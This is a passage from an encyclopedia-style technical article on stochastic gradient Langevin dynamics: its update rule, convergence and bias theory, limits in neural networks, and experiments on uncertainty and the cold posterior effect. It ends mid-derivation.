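# Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics and Its Use in Neural Network Analysis

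## How the algorithm turns gradient steps into posterior samples

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is an algorithm used in Bayesian statistics and machine learning to draw approximate samples from the posterior distribution of a model's parameters. At each step, it moves the parameters along a gradient computed on a small random portion of the dataset and adds Gaussian noise. The parameter values it passes through serve as the samples. Welling and Teh (2011) introduced SGLD at the International Conference on Machine Learning in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, for datasets too large for the standard Bayesian methods. The paper won the conference's Test of Time Award ten years later (OxCSML, 2021). Researchers have since used SGLD on neural networks to estimate the uncertainty of predictions and to measure the loss surface around a trained model. They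 have also asked whether its samples follow the posterior in these networks, and what the samples are useful for when they do not.

### The posterior and the cost of sampling from it

A statistical model with parameters θ assigns a probability p(x | θ) to each data point x. Before looking at any data, a Bayesian statistician also chooses a prior p(θ), a distribution over the parameters themselves. Given N independent data points X = {x₁, …, x_N}, Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior:

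$$p(\theta \mid X) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid \theta)$$

Suppose someone fits a straight line to ten noisy measurements. Many slopes fit the points about equally well. An optimiser returns only the best one, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, and does not show how many others fit nearly as well. The posterior gives every slope a weight. With ten measurements the weight spreads over a wide range of slopes, and with ten thousand it gathers in a narrow one, so the width of the posterior shows how uncertain the slope still is. The predictive distribution includes that uncertainty by averaging the model's predictions over the posterior. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for averaging, that it can reduce overfitting and miscalibration (confidence that does not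 match accuracy), both common in large neural networks.

The sign ∝ hides a difficulty. To turn the product into actual probabilities one has to divide by its integral over all possible θ, which is hopeless when θ has many dimensions. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) gets round this with a random walk through parameter space, built so that in the long run it visits each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability. In the classic version, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the walk stands at θ, draws a candidate θ′ from some proposal distribution q(θ′ | θ), and moves there with probability

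$$\min\left[1,\; \frac{p(\theta' \mid X)\,q(\theta \mid \theta')}{p(\theta \mid X)\,q(\theta' \mid \theta)}\right]$$

If the accept-reject test rejects a proposed move, the walk stays where it is for that step. The unknown integral cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the acceptance ratio. The test makes the posterior the walk's stationary distribution, meaning the distribution it settles into.

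The test also takes the most computation. Bardenet, Doucet and Holmes (2015) point out in *On Markov chain Monte Carlo methods for tall data* that the ratio contains the likelihood of every data point, so each iteration has to go through the whole dataset. In *Austerity in MCMC Land*, Korattikara, Chen and Welling (2013) criticise the algorithm for doing on the order of N computations to obtain one bit of information, whether to accept or reject. A useful chain needs thousands of these iterations, while an optimiser working on the same model makes progress from a handful of data points at a time.

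### Two ingredients and one update

SGLD combines stochastic gradient ascent, an optimiser that goes back to Robbins and Monro in 1951, with a particular kind of MCMC. At each step, the optimiser picks a minibatch of n data points, uses only those points to estimate the gradient of the log posterior, and moves the parameters a short way uphill. Each estimate is noisy, but the errors average out over many steps.

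The MCMC ingredient is Langevin dynamics, which comes from physics. Picture a particle that drifts towards regions of high probability while random kicks knock it about. In continuous time its motion obeys

$$d\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla \log p(\theta \mid X)\,dt + dB_t$$

where B is Brownian motion. Under mild conditions this process has exactly the posterior as its stationary distribution, as Nemeth and Fearnhead (2019), in *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo*, explain in their review. A computer has to take finite steps, though, and finite steps introduce an error. The traditional repair is to treat each Langevin step as a Metropolis–Hastings proposal and test it. Neal (2012), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, traces that version to a 1978 paper by Rossky, Doll and Friedman on physical simulation. It needs the full gradient for the step and the full likelihood for the test,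 so the whole dataset comes back in twice.

Welling and Teh kept the Langevin noise, replaced the full gradient with the minibatch estimate, and dropped the test:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\varepsilon_t}{2}\left(\nabla \log p(\theta_t) + \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla \log p(x_{ti} \mid \theta_t)\right) + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \varepsilon_t I)$$

Here θ_t is the parameter vector after t steps, ε_t is the step size, and x_{t1}, …, x_{tn} are the n data points in the current minibatch. The factor N/n scales the minibatch sum to the full dataset, which makes the bracket an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the log posterior. The last term, η_t, is the injected noise, drawn for each parameter at each step from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance ε_t. Without η_t, the update would be ordinary stochastic gradient ascent, which converges to a local peak of the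 posterior if the steps shrink suitably.

Many papers write this update with a different step-size convention. Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, multiply the gradient by γ and add noise of variance 2γ. Mensch and colleagues do the same but write δ instead of γ. Setting ε = 2γ recovers the form with gradient step ε/2 and noise variance ε. A step size taken from a paper that uses one convention will be wrong by a factor of two in code that uses the other.

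### Why the test can go

The update includes the injected noise that Langevin dynamics requires, but it also contains gradient noise, which comes from the choice of minibatch and is not tuned to suit the posterior. Welling and Teh argue that the gradient noise becomes negligible as the step size shrinks.

The minibatch gradient equals the true gradient g(θ) plus an error h with mean zero and variance V. The update multiplies that error by ε/2, so it adds noise with variance ε²V/4 to the parameters. The injected noise has variance ε, so the ratio of gradient noise variance to injected noise variance is εV/4, which goes to zero with ε. If V were 400, for instance, the two variances would be equal at ε = 0.01, but at ε = 0.0001 the gradient noise would have a hundredth of the injected variance. Once ε is small enough, the update is practically a Langevin step with the exact gradient.

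The error from taking finite steps also shrinks as ε falls. The rejection rate of a Metropolis–Hastings test would approach zero, so the algorithm can skip the test, which was the only remaining step that needed the whole dataset.

The chain's transition rule changes as the step size shrinks, so the usual convergence results for MCMC do not apply directly. Welling and Teh address this by grouping the steps into blocks, each long enough that its step sizes add up to the same small number ε₀. The parameters barely move within a block, so its gradient steps add up to roughly (ε₀/2)g(θ), which is one exact gradient step of size ε₀. The injected noise adds up to a term of size √ε₀. The accumulated gradient noise depends on the sum of the squared step sizes in the block, which becomes negligible in late blocks. The sequence of late blocks therefore behaves like Langevin dynamics with a constant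 step size ε₀.

This works only if the step sizes satisfy two conditions, inherited from Robbins and Monro:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\varepsilon_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\varepsilon_t^2 < \infty$$

The left-hand condition lets the parameters travel any distance from any starting point and ensures that enough steps always remain to fill another block. The right-hand condition makes the gradient noise die away. A schedule of the form ε_t = a(b + t)^(−c) satisfies both conditions when 0.5 < c ≤ 1. Welling and Teh used c = 0.55 in the experiments whose schedules they specify, which is close to the slowest decay the conditions allow.

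Welling and Teh track the error terms loosely in places. For example, the error they allow for each block is of the same order in ε₀ as the gradient step it accompanies. Nemeth and Fearnhead call the reasoning an "informal argument", and Welling and Teh listed a solid proof of convergence as future work. Teh, Thiery and Vollmer (2014) later supplied one in *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*.

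Convergence as the step size shrinks to zero also doesn't guarantee accurate samples at the step size someone actually uses. Korattikara and colleagues (Welling among them) built a toy example in which omitting the Metropolis–Hastings test causes large errors: a regression with one parameter, 10,000 synthetic data points, and a prior strong enough to compete with the data. They ran SGLD with ε = 5 × 10⁻⁶. Occasionally the injected noise moved the chain off the peak of the posterior into a neighbouring valley of low probability, where the gradient is very steep. The next gradient step threw the chain far out on the other side, and it took a long time to return. As a result, the histogram of samples was badly distorted. A Metropolis–Hastings test would have rejected most of the jumps into the valley. When the researchers restored an approximate version of the test that used only 500 data points,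 the samples became almost indistinguishable from the true posterior.

### When to start collecting, and how to average

Early in a run, while ε is large, gradient noise dominates and SGLD behaves like an optimiser. As ε shrinks, the injected noise becomes the larger of the two and the chain begins to sample. The update rule is the same throughout, so a user who wants posterior samples needs a way to tell when sampling has begun.

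Welling and Teh derive one from the two variances. For each data point in the minibatch, take its score, the gradient of its log likelihood plus a 1/N share of the gradient of the log prior. Let V_s be the covariance matrix of these scores across the minibatch. The gradient noise then has covariance (N²/n)V_s before the step size scales it. They also allow for preconditioning, a matrix M that rescales both the gradient step and the injected noise so that steep and shallow directions get suitable step lengths. The injected noise dominates in every direction when

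$$\alpha = \frac{\varepsilon_t N^2}{4n}\,\lambda_{\max}\!\left(M^{1/2} V_s M^{1/2}\right) \ll 1$$

where λ_max denotes the largest eigenvalue. The quantity α is the sampling threshold. With no preconditioning M is the identity matrix, and α is simply the ratio of gradient noise to injected noise in the direction where the gradient noise is worst.

Because of the N² in the formula, large datasets require very small step sizes. With 32,561 data points, batches of 10, and a largest eigenvalue of 1, reducing α to 0.1 requires a step size of about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

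Averaging needs some care as well. To estimate the posterior mean of some function f, ordinary MCMC takes the plain average of f over the samples. In SGLD the late steps are tiny, so late samples are numerous and nearly identical to their neighbours, and a plain average gives them too much influence. Welling and Teh weight each sample by its step size:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\theta)] \approx \frac{\sum_t \varepsilon_t f(\theta_t)}{\sum_t \varepsilon_t}$$

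They reason that the chain moves through the distribution at a rate proportional to the step size ε, so each sample carries independent information in proportion to its step size.

### The experiments of 2011

Welling and Teh tested the algorithm on three kinds of model, none of them a deep network. The largest had just over a hundred parameters.

The simplest experiment from 2011 used a mixture of two Gaussians with two unknown parameters and 100 data points, generated with the parameters at (0, 1). The posterior has one peak there and another at (1, −1). The run used a batch size of 1 and made 10,000 sweeps through the data, a million updates in all, while ε fell from 0.01 to 0.0001. The samples covered both peaks and closely matched the true posterior. Plots of the two noise variances showed that the gradient noise dominated at first and the injected noise later, as the argument predicts.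 In a further run, with ε falling from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁸, the rate at which a Metropolis–Hastings test would have rejected moves dropped towards zero. This experiment is the clearest evidence for sampling among the 2011 results, because with two parameters the samples can be compared with the true posterior.

The next experiment applied SGLD to logistic regression on a9a, a dataset of 32,561 observations with 123 features. Each of 50 runs used batches of 10 and trained on a random 80% of the data. Accuracy on the remaining 20% levelled off in less than one pass through the data, and the joint probability of the data and parameters levelled off in at most ten. These results support the claim that SGLD learns efficiently. They are much weaker evidence that it samples correctly, because a good optimiser would also reach high accuracy quickly and the experiment did not compare the samples with a reference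 posterior.

The last model was independent components analysis, which takes several recordings of mixed signals and estimates a matrix that separates them into their sources. This time Welling and Teh compared SGLD with a reference sampler, Langevin dynamics with the full gradient and the accept-reject test. In the artificial data, which had 1,000 points and six channels, three of the sources were Gaussian, and independent components analysis cannot tell Gaussian sources apart. SGLD ran for 500,000 iterations with batches of 100 and reached α = 0.1 after about 10,000 iterations. It visited several peaks, presumably different blends of the three Gaussian sources, while the reference sampler explored two. The estimated uncertainty of those components varied strongly between the samplers and from one run to the next, so the reference was not a fully reliable check on a posterior this complicated.

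The two samplers agreed much better on real data, which consisted of ten channels of magnetic recordings of brain activity (MEG) with 17,730 time points. They gave very similar uncertainties for every component, and two-dimensional plots of their samples looked alike. SGLD produced 500,000 samples in 800 seconds, while the reference sampler took 9,000 seconds to produce 100,000.

Those timings overstate SGLD's advantage. Its step sizes followed the schedule (0.1/N)t^(−0.55), while the reference sampler used a constant step size of 1/N. Under Welling and Teh's rule, independent information grows with the sum of the step sizes, which is about 81/N for the SGLD run and 100,000/N for the reference run, before allowing for rejected moves. The smaller total was apparently enough to trace the shape of the posterior around a starting point that a standard optimiser had already found, but the run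 is weak evidence that SGLD would have found other peaks if there had been any.

### What the method still costs

Welling and Teh were frank about the price of small steps. At the sampling threshold, and without preconditioning, the step size works out at roughly

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{4\alpha n}{N}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the posterior and λ_min its smallest eigenvalue, the variance in the narrowest direction. A random walk whose steps have variance ε needs about σ²/ε of them to cover a distance σ. Crossing even the narrowest direction therefore takes about N/(4αn) steps, which is on the order of N/n. Each step reads n data points, so one crossing costs about as much as reading the whole dataset, and the paper concedes that the method is "not a silver bullet". For a9a in batches of 10, with α = 0.1, it comes to some 8,000 steps. A long, thin posterior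 takes longer still to cross lengthways, which is why preconditioning matters. What they claim for SGLD is mostly convenience: one update rule that passes from optimising to sampling without intervention, and some protection against overfitting even for users who never check the threshold.

Their other reservation is that the argument for correctness needs the step size ε to go to zero, but the chain mixes more slowly as ε shrinks, so it takes longer to move through the distribution and become independent of its starting point. They suggest holding the step size constant once the rejection rate would be negligible, or using SGLD only to reach the right region and then switching to another MCMC method. Both options need more manual tuning, and they left them outside the paper's scope. Brosse and colleagues observe that most users have kept the step size constant in practice. A constant step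 size leaves a bias that further sampling does not remove.

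## What the theorems show about its bias

### Steps that shrink to zero

The bias disappears in the long run if the step sizes fall to zero and have an infinite sum. Teh, Thiery and Vollmer prove this in *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* for posteriors whose gradient pulls the parameters back towards the centre and grows no faster than linearly with distance. Under these conditions, the step-weighted average of a function over the samples converges to its average over the posterior. The squared step sizes may also have an infinite sum, which Welling and Teh's conditions ruled out.

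The best schedule turns out to need that freedom. Teh, Thiery and Vollmer also prove a central limit theorem, which gives the size of the error after m steps. Let T be the sum of the step sizes so far. Random fluctuation contributes an error of order 1/√T, and the finite steps contribute a bias of order (Σε²)/T. If the step size at iteration m is proportional to m^(−c), with c below a half, the fluctuation falls as m^(−(1−c)/2) and the bias as m^(−c). The two balance at c = 1/3, where the error falls as m^(−1/3) and the mean squared error as m^(−2/3). (The paper's abstract gives m^(−1/3) for the mean squared error, but the theorem and the simulations both give m^(−2/3).)

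The error of an ordinary MCMC estimate falls as m^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many steps. Halving SGLD's error takes eight times as many on the best schedule, and about 22 times as many with c = 0.55, the value Welling and Teh used. Teh, Thiery and Vollmer attribute the slower rate to the shrinking steps rather than to the minibatches. These rates describe very long runs, and short runs can behave differently. In a logistic regression with 1,000 data points and three parameters, tuned SGLD estimated a posterior variance more accurately during the first few passes through the data than Langevin dynamics with the accept-reject test did.

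### A fixed step, worked through

With a fixed step size, the chain settles into a stationary distribution that differs from the posterior. *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh, 2015) expands the resulting bias in powers of the step size. The leading term contains a discretisation error, which would remain with exact gradients, and an error proportional to the variance of the gradient noise. For small batches, that variance grows as the square of the dataset size, so the error from gradient noise soon dominates.

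They illustrate this with a model simple enough to solve exactly. Take N = 100,000 data points from a Gaussian with variance 1 and unknown mean θ, and a flat prior. The posterior is a Gaussian centred on the sample mean x̄ with variance 1/A, where A = N, and the gradient of its logarithm is −A(θ − x̄). A batch of n = 100 points gives this gradient plus an error h with variance V = N²/n = 10⁸. One SGLD step is then

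$$\theta_{t+1}-\bar{x} = \left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon A}{2}\right)(\theta_t-\bar{x}) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}h_t + \eta_t$$

The three terms on the right are independent, so their variances add. Once the chain has settled, its variance s is the same before and after a step:

$$s = \left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon A}{2}\right)^2 s + \frac{\varepsilon^2 V}{4} + \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s = \frac{1+\varepsilon V/4}{A\,(1-\varepsilon A/4)}$$

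The true variance is 1/A. The factor 1 − εA/4 in the denominator comes from discretisation error, and the term εV/4 in the numerator is the ratio of gradient noise to injected noise used in the sampling threshold. The samples have the correct mean at any step size small enough for the chain to be stable, so the only error is in their variance.

At ε = 1/N, discretisation alone would make the variance a third too large. The gradient noise multiplies this inflated variance by 251, which makes it about 335 times the true variance. A standard deviation for θ estimated from these samples would be about 18 times the true value.

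A step size of 4 × 10⁻⁹ reduces the excess to about 10%, nearly all of it from gradient noise. But each step closes only 0.02% of the distance to x̄, so the chain needs about 5,000 steps to produce each roughly independent sample. At 100 data points per step, this takes five passes through the data.

Vollmer and colleagues propose correcting for the gradient noise by estimating it and injecting that much less noise. This cancels the gradient-noise error to first order in ε. In the example, it would cut the 10% excess to about 0.3%. The correction can't work at the larger step size, ε = 1/N, because the gradient noise alone is 250 times the total noise the chain should have. Their comparison on 1,000 data points fits this. With batches of 10, plain SGLD was more accurate than the corrected version at large step sizes but not at small ones. With batches of 200, the corrected version was more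 accurate at every step size they used.

They also bound the mean squared error of a run of K steps by a constant times ε² + 1/(Kε). A larger step size ε increases the first term, which comes from bias, while a smaller one increases the second by slowing the mixing. The best fixed step size is of order K^(−1/3), so choosing it requires knowing the length of the run in advance. It gives a mean squared error of order K^(−2/3), the same rate as the best shrinking schedule.

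### Why more data does not help

In the Gaussian example with ε = 1/N, a larger dataset makes the bias worse. As N grows, the chain's variance approaches 1/(3n), a standard deviation of about 0.058 for batches of 100, while the posterior's standard deviation keeps shrinking as 1/√N. The injected noise contributes little to the chain's variance. Removing it, which leaves plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), reduces the variance only from 335 to 333 times the true value.

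Brosse and colleagues prove that this happens well beyond the example. They assume that the negative log posterior is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature at every point and in every direction is at least some positive bound, and that this bound grows in proportion to N. They also assume that each data point's contribution is convex, with bounded second, third and fourth derivatives. They compare distributions by the Wasserstein distance of order two, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance achievable by pairing samples from one distribution with samples from the other.

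With steps proportional to 1/N, the distance between the stationary distributions of SGLD and SGD shrinks as 1/√N, but the distance between SGLD's stationary distribution and the posterior does not shrink to zero. Brosse and colleagues prove the second result in full for linear regression with one parameter. For the wider class, they derive approximations, accurate for small steps, in which the covariance of the SGLD samples stays above a positive constant however large N becomes.

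Their experiments are consistent with the theorems. They simulated logistic regressions with two parameters and between 100 and 100,000 data points, and averaged 100 runs of each algorithm. The distance from the mean of the samples to the peak of the posterior fell as 1/N for Langevin dynamics with the full gradient, but levelled off for both SGLD and SGD. They also used subsets of covertype, a real classification dataset, with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 points. There, the variance of the gradient noise grew as N², and SGLD and SGD gave very similar test likelihoods at large N. The full-gradient chain required too much computation to run on covertype, so this result is better evidence that SGLD resembles SGD than that it misses the posterior.

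Paulin and Whalley (2026), in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, show how the bias depends on the kind of gradient noise. They again assume strong convexity and a gradient that changes at a limited rate. They prove that the Wasserstein distance to the posterior is at most of order ε if the gradient noise has a finite fourth moment, and at most of order √ε if only its variance is finite. To show that finite variance alone cannot give the better rate, they construct noise that is almost always zero but occasionally takes a huge value. As the spikes become rarer and larger, with the variance held fixed, the bias rises towards order √ε.

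Such a guarantee can hold even when the samples are very poor. In the Gaussian example with ε = 1/N, the bound is about 0.12 and the actual distance is about 0.055, both far larger than the posterior's standard deviation of 0.003. With ε = 4 × 10⁻⁹, the bound is about 0.0006, which is small enough to guarantee samples close to the posterior.

### Control variates and the cost of accuracy

Brosse and colleagues also analyse a remedy, which uses control variates. It needs a reference point θ*, ideally the peak of the posterior. Each data point then contributes the difference between its gradient at θ and its gradient at θ*:

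$$\nabla \log p(\theta) - \nabla \log p(\theta^*) + \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\nabla \log p(x_i\mid\theta) - \nabla \log p(x_i\mid\theta^*)\right]$$

The full gradient is zero at the peak θ*, so subtracting each data point's gradient there introduces no bias. Near θ*, the differences between the gradients at the current point and at θ* are small, so the gradient noise is small too. On covertype, the variance of this noise grew as N instead of N². In the Gaussian example, every data point gives the same difference, so there is no gradient noise and only the discretisation error remains.

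Under the same assumptions as before, Brosse and colleagues show that this version comes about as close to the posterior as the full-gradient chain, using computation that does not grow with N once θ* has been found. Finding θ* takes time proportional to N. An approximate peak is enough if its expected squared error is of order 1/N, which puts it within about one posterior width of the true peak. The noise grows as the chain moves away from θ*, so the method suits a posterior concentrated around a single peak.

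Without control variates, minibatches save little computation. In *The True Cost of SGLD*, Nagapetyan, Duncan and colleagues (2017) analyze the computation needed to estimate a posterior average to within 1/√N, roughly the width of the posterior. For strongly convex problems, it is of order N log N, with the full gradient or with minibatches of any size. Control variates reduce it to order log N, not counting the computation needed to find the posterior's peak.

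In the Gaussian example, the computation needed for an independent sample doesn't depend on the batch size n, because the sampling threshold allows a step size proportional to n/N². Doubling the batch halves the number of steps but doubles the computation in each, so an independent sample always takes five passes through the data. Even the full-gradient chain needs about five with the largest step that keeps discretisation error within 10%. In simulations of a Gaussian model and logistic regression with up to 100,000 data points, Nagapetyan and colleagues found that runs using the same amount of computation had about the same error whatever the batch size.

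At a constant batch size, the step size must therefore shrink as 1/N², and the step sizes people use in machine learning look far too large for that. Nagapetyan and colleagues suggest that SGLD's good results there may come from averaging over the path of SGD rather than from accurate sampling. Their theorems do not test this idea, but it is consistent with Brosse and colleagues' finding that SGLD behaves similarly to SGD.

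### Where the guarantees stop

None of the strongly convex results applies to a typical neural network. Swapping two hidden units doesn't change the function the network computes, so the loss has several equally good minima, whereas a strongly convex function has only one. Networks also have degenerate minima, where the loss has zero curvature in some directions and a quadratic approximation fails.

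The consistency theorem does not require convexity, but it does limit how fast the gradient can grow. A potential with one parameter shows what happens without that limit. Let the negative log posterior be θ⁴, which is flat at the bottom and very steep further out. Ignoring the noise, one step gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - 2\varepsilon\theta_t^3 = \theta_t\,(1-2\varepsilon\theta_t^2)$$

The step crosses zero once εθ² exceeds ½. Once εθ² exceeds 1, it lands farther from zero than it started, and the next step overshoots by even more. With ε = 0.01 and a start at θ = 11, the chain moves to −15.6, 60.6, and then −4,390. Langevin dynamics in continuous time does not diverge this way because it never takes a finite step.

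A chain near the minimum can still work in practice. Almost all of this posterior lies between −2 and 2, and at ε = 0.01 the injected noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a chain that starts near zero has a negligible chance of reaching 10. The global guarantee fails because it has to hold from every starting point and for all time.

The same steep growth appears as soon as a network has two layers. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) consider deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of weight matrices with no nonlinear function in between. They prove that the squared-error loss of such a network with L layers is, with probability one, a polynomial of degree 2L in the weights, because the output is a product of L matrices and the loss squares it. The theorems can apply to a one-layer network, where the gradient grows linearly, but with two layers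 the loss has degree four and its gradient can grow as the cube of the distance. A Gaussian prior does not fix this, because its gradient grows only linearly.

The smallest case has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and a target output of zero. Its loss is proportional to (w₁w₂)², which is the θ⁴ potential again along the line w₁ = w₂ = θ. The lemma does not apply directly to ordinary networks, which are more complicated than deep linear ones, but it shows that the guarantees already fail for the simplest networks with more than one layer. Hitchcock and Hoogland report that SGLD can nevertheless recover local features of the loss surface, and they call explaining this an open theoretical problem.

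### Movement among degenerate minima

The loss (w₁w₂)² is zero along both axes, so a sampler can move through a connected set of perfect solutions. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies where it would go. The paper considers continuous-time Langevin dynamics that starts on the set where the loss is zero, with the loss multiplied by a factor β. In the limit as β grows to infinity, the process cannot leave that set.

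Larsson sorts the points of the set by their local learning coefficient (LLC), an exponent that measures how fast the volume of low-loss parameters near a point shrinks as the loss tolerance decreases. A lower LLC means a larger volume of low-loss parameters near the point. Larsson sorts points with the same LLC by a logarithmic factor in the volume.

The loss w₁⁴w₂², which is also zero on both axes, illustrates the motion. Its LLC is ½ along most of the w₁ axis and ¼ on the w₂ axis. A process on the w₁ axis sits in a valley that widens towards the origin, so random noise pushes it inwards on average, with a force that grows without limit as it gets closer. According to Larsson's heuristic calculation, it reaches the origin, passes onto the w₂ axis and never leaves that axis. With (w₁w₂)², the loss of the two-layer network, the process moves to the origin and stops there.

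Larsson proves a general result about Dirichlet forms, which are integrals that determine how a random process moves. For each group of points with the same LLC and logarithmic factor, the rescaled forms of the original process converge to a form that describes random motion within the group. Inside the region under study, that motion can leave the group only by reaching points with more low-loss volume around them. This suggests a drift towards ever more degenerate minima, which would carry the sampler away from its starting point even though the loss stays near zero. Larsson leaves open whether the process itself converges to this motion and how the motions in different groups join where the groups meet. The analysis also excludes finite steps and the uneven noise of minibatch gradients, and it requires a real-analytic loss, which rules out networks with activations such as ReLU.

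## Tests of its predictions and uncertainty estimates in neural networks

The guarantees for SGLD do not extend to neural networks, so the case for using it on them depends on experiments. Most of these experiments score its predictions on held-out data, which tests only indirectly whether the samples follow the posterior.

### From samples to predictions

Each SGLD sample is a complete network. To approximate the predictive distribution for an input x, one runs x through S sampled networks and averages the probabilities they give to each answer y:

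$$p(y \mid x, X) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s)$$

Suppose SGLD has produced three networks that tell cats from dogs. They give these probabilities of "cat":

| Photo | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Blurred animal | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Hairless cat, a breed absent from the training data | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

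The last two averages are equal for different reasons. All three networks give uncertain predictions for the blurred photo. Their predictions for the hairless cat differ because the training data did not determine how to classify such an animal. The spread between networks can therefore help distinguish an unfamiliar input from an ambiguous one when the average alone would not.

The test log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, so higher is better. Many papers report its negative (NLL), for which lower is better. On the hairless cat, the averaged prediction scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, while the individual networks score −0.05, −2.30 and −0.80, an average of −1.05. Confident mistakes lower the score sharply, and averaging the networks' predictions reduces this effect.

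Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Researchers compute it by sorting predictions into groups by confidence and weighting each group's gap by the group's size. If a model is 85% confident about each of 100 photos and gets 75 right, the gap for that group is 0.10.

Out-of-distribution detection tests measure how well a score, such as disagreement or low confidence, separates familiar inputs from inputs from another source. The usual metric is the AUC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

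### Three changes to the update

Preconditioning needs a rule for setting each parameter's step length. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks*, borrowed one from RMSProp, an optimiser that tracks the recent size of each parameter's gradient. Let ĝ be SGLD's estimate of the gradient of the log posterior, and ḡ the average gradient of the log likelihood over the minibatch. For each parameter separately, the update is

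$$v_t = \rho\, v_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\,\bar g_t^2, \qquad G_t = \frac{1}{c+\sqrt{v_t}}$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\varepsilon_t}{2}\left(G_t\,\hat g_t + \Gamma_t\right) + \mathcal{N}(0,\,\varepsilon_t G_t)$$

The constant ρ sets how long old gradients affect the running average v, and c prevents division by zero. A parameter whose gradients are usually around 10 gets G ≈ 0.1, while one with gradients around 0.1 gets G ≈ 10. The term Γ corrects for changes in G as the parameters move. It takes a lot of computation, and practitioners leave it out, as Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) note in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* Leaving it out adds another bias.

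Momentum addresses the slowness of a random walk. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the parameters as a particle with momentum, simulates its motion over the loss surface for many small steps, and then applies an accept-reject test. Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, showed that simply putting minibatch gradients into this scheme can be "arbitrarily bad", because gradient noise keeps disturbing the momentum. They compare it to a hockey puck in a random wind, which friction stops from running away on a street but not on ice. Their method, SGHMC, adds a friction φ:

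$$m_t = (1-h\varphi)\,m_{t-1} + h\,\hat g_t + \sqrt{2h\varphi}\,R_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + h\,m_t$$

Here m is the momentum, h is the step size, and R is standard Gaussian noise. If hφ = 1, the old momentum drops out of the update, which is then exactly SGLD with ε = 2h². With less friction, the parameters keep moving in a similar direction for many steps.

A recent experiment suggests that momentum can improve accuracy. In *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks*, Millard, Murphy and colleagues (2026) moved a weighted population of networks by either Langevin steps or short HMC steps, which use momentum. After 200 iterations with a fixed minibatch, the Langevin networks classified 92.5% of handwritten digits correctly and the HMC networks 97.6%, in similar running time.

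The third change concerns only the step size. In *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) repeatedly lowered it from high to low, resetting it at the start of each cycle. Large steps early in a cycle move the parameters to new regions, and small steps at the end reduce the sampling error. Wenzel and colleagues used 50-epoch cycles (an epoch is one pass through the data) and kept one network per cycle, which gave 27 networks from a run of 1,500 epochs.

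### The cold posterior effect

The early results obtained with these methods say less about the posterior than they seemed to. Wenzel and colleagues found that Li and colleagues had, through an implementation mistake, sampled from a much sharper distribution than the posterior, and that Zhang and colleagues' original code had done so inadvertently too. (Zhang and colleagues later added a study of the matter.)

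The sharper distribution is a cold posterior, which raises the whole posterior to the power 1/T for a temperature T below 1. SGLD targets it if the injected noise has variance εT instead of ε. At T = 0.01, each data point counts a hundred times and the variance of a Gaussian prior shrinks by a factor of 100. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) distinguishes a cold posterior from a tempered one, which rescales only the likelihood. The two early papers used T = 1/√N, which is about 0.0045 for 50,000 images.

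Wenzel and colleagues then varied the temperature deliberately, using a sampler with momentum, preconditioning and cyclical steps. They trained ResNet-20, an image classifier, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and a CNN-LSTM, a text network, on 20,000 film reviews from IMDB. At T = 1, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and log-likelihood improved markedly below T = 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 both were better than at T = 1. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

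If those samples followed the posterior at T = 1, the posterior itself predicts badly, and a more accurate sampler would not help. Wenzel and colleagues therefore checked whether sampler error could explain the poor predictions. Their sampler agreed closely with HMC on networks with ten hidden units per layer and data drawn from the model itself, and both predicted best at T = 1. But this check used full batches, so it tested the effect of omitting the accept-reject step, not the effect of gradient noise. On CIFAR-10 they varied the batch size from 32 to 256, and a temperature below 1 was best at every size. That range changes the variance of the gradient noise only eightfold, which is not enough to rule out a bias from it.

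The Gaussian example from the theory shows how such a bias could favour cold temperatures. At temperature T, the chain's variance becomes

$$s = \frac{T+\varepsilon V/4}{A\,(1-\varepsilon A/4)}$$

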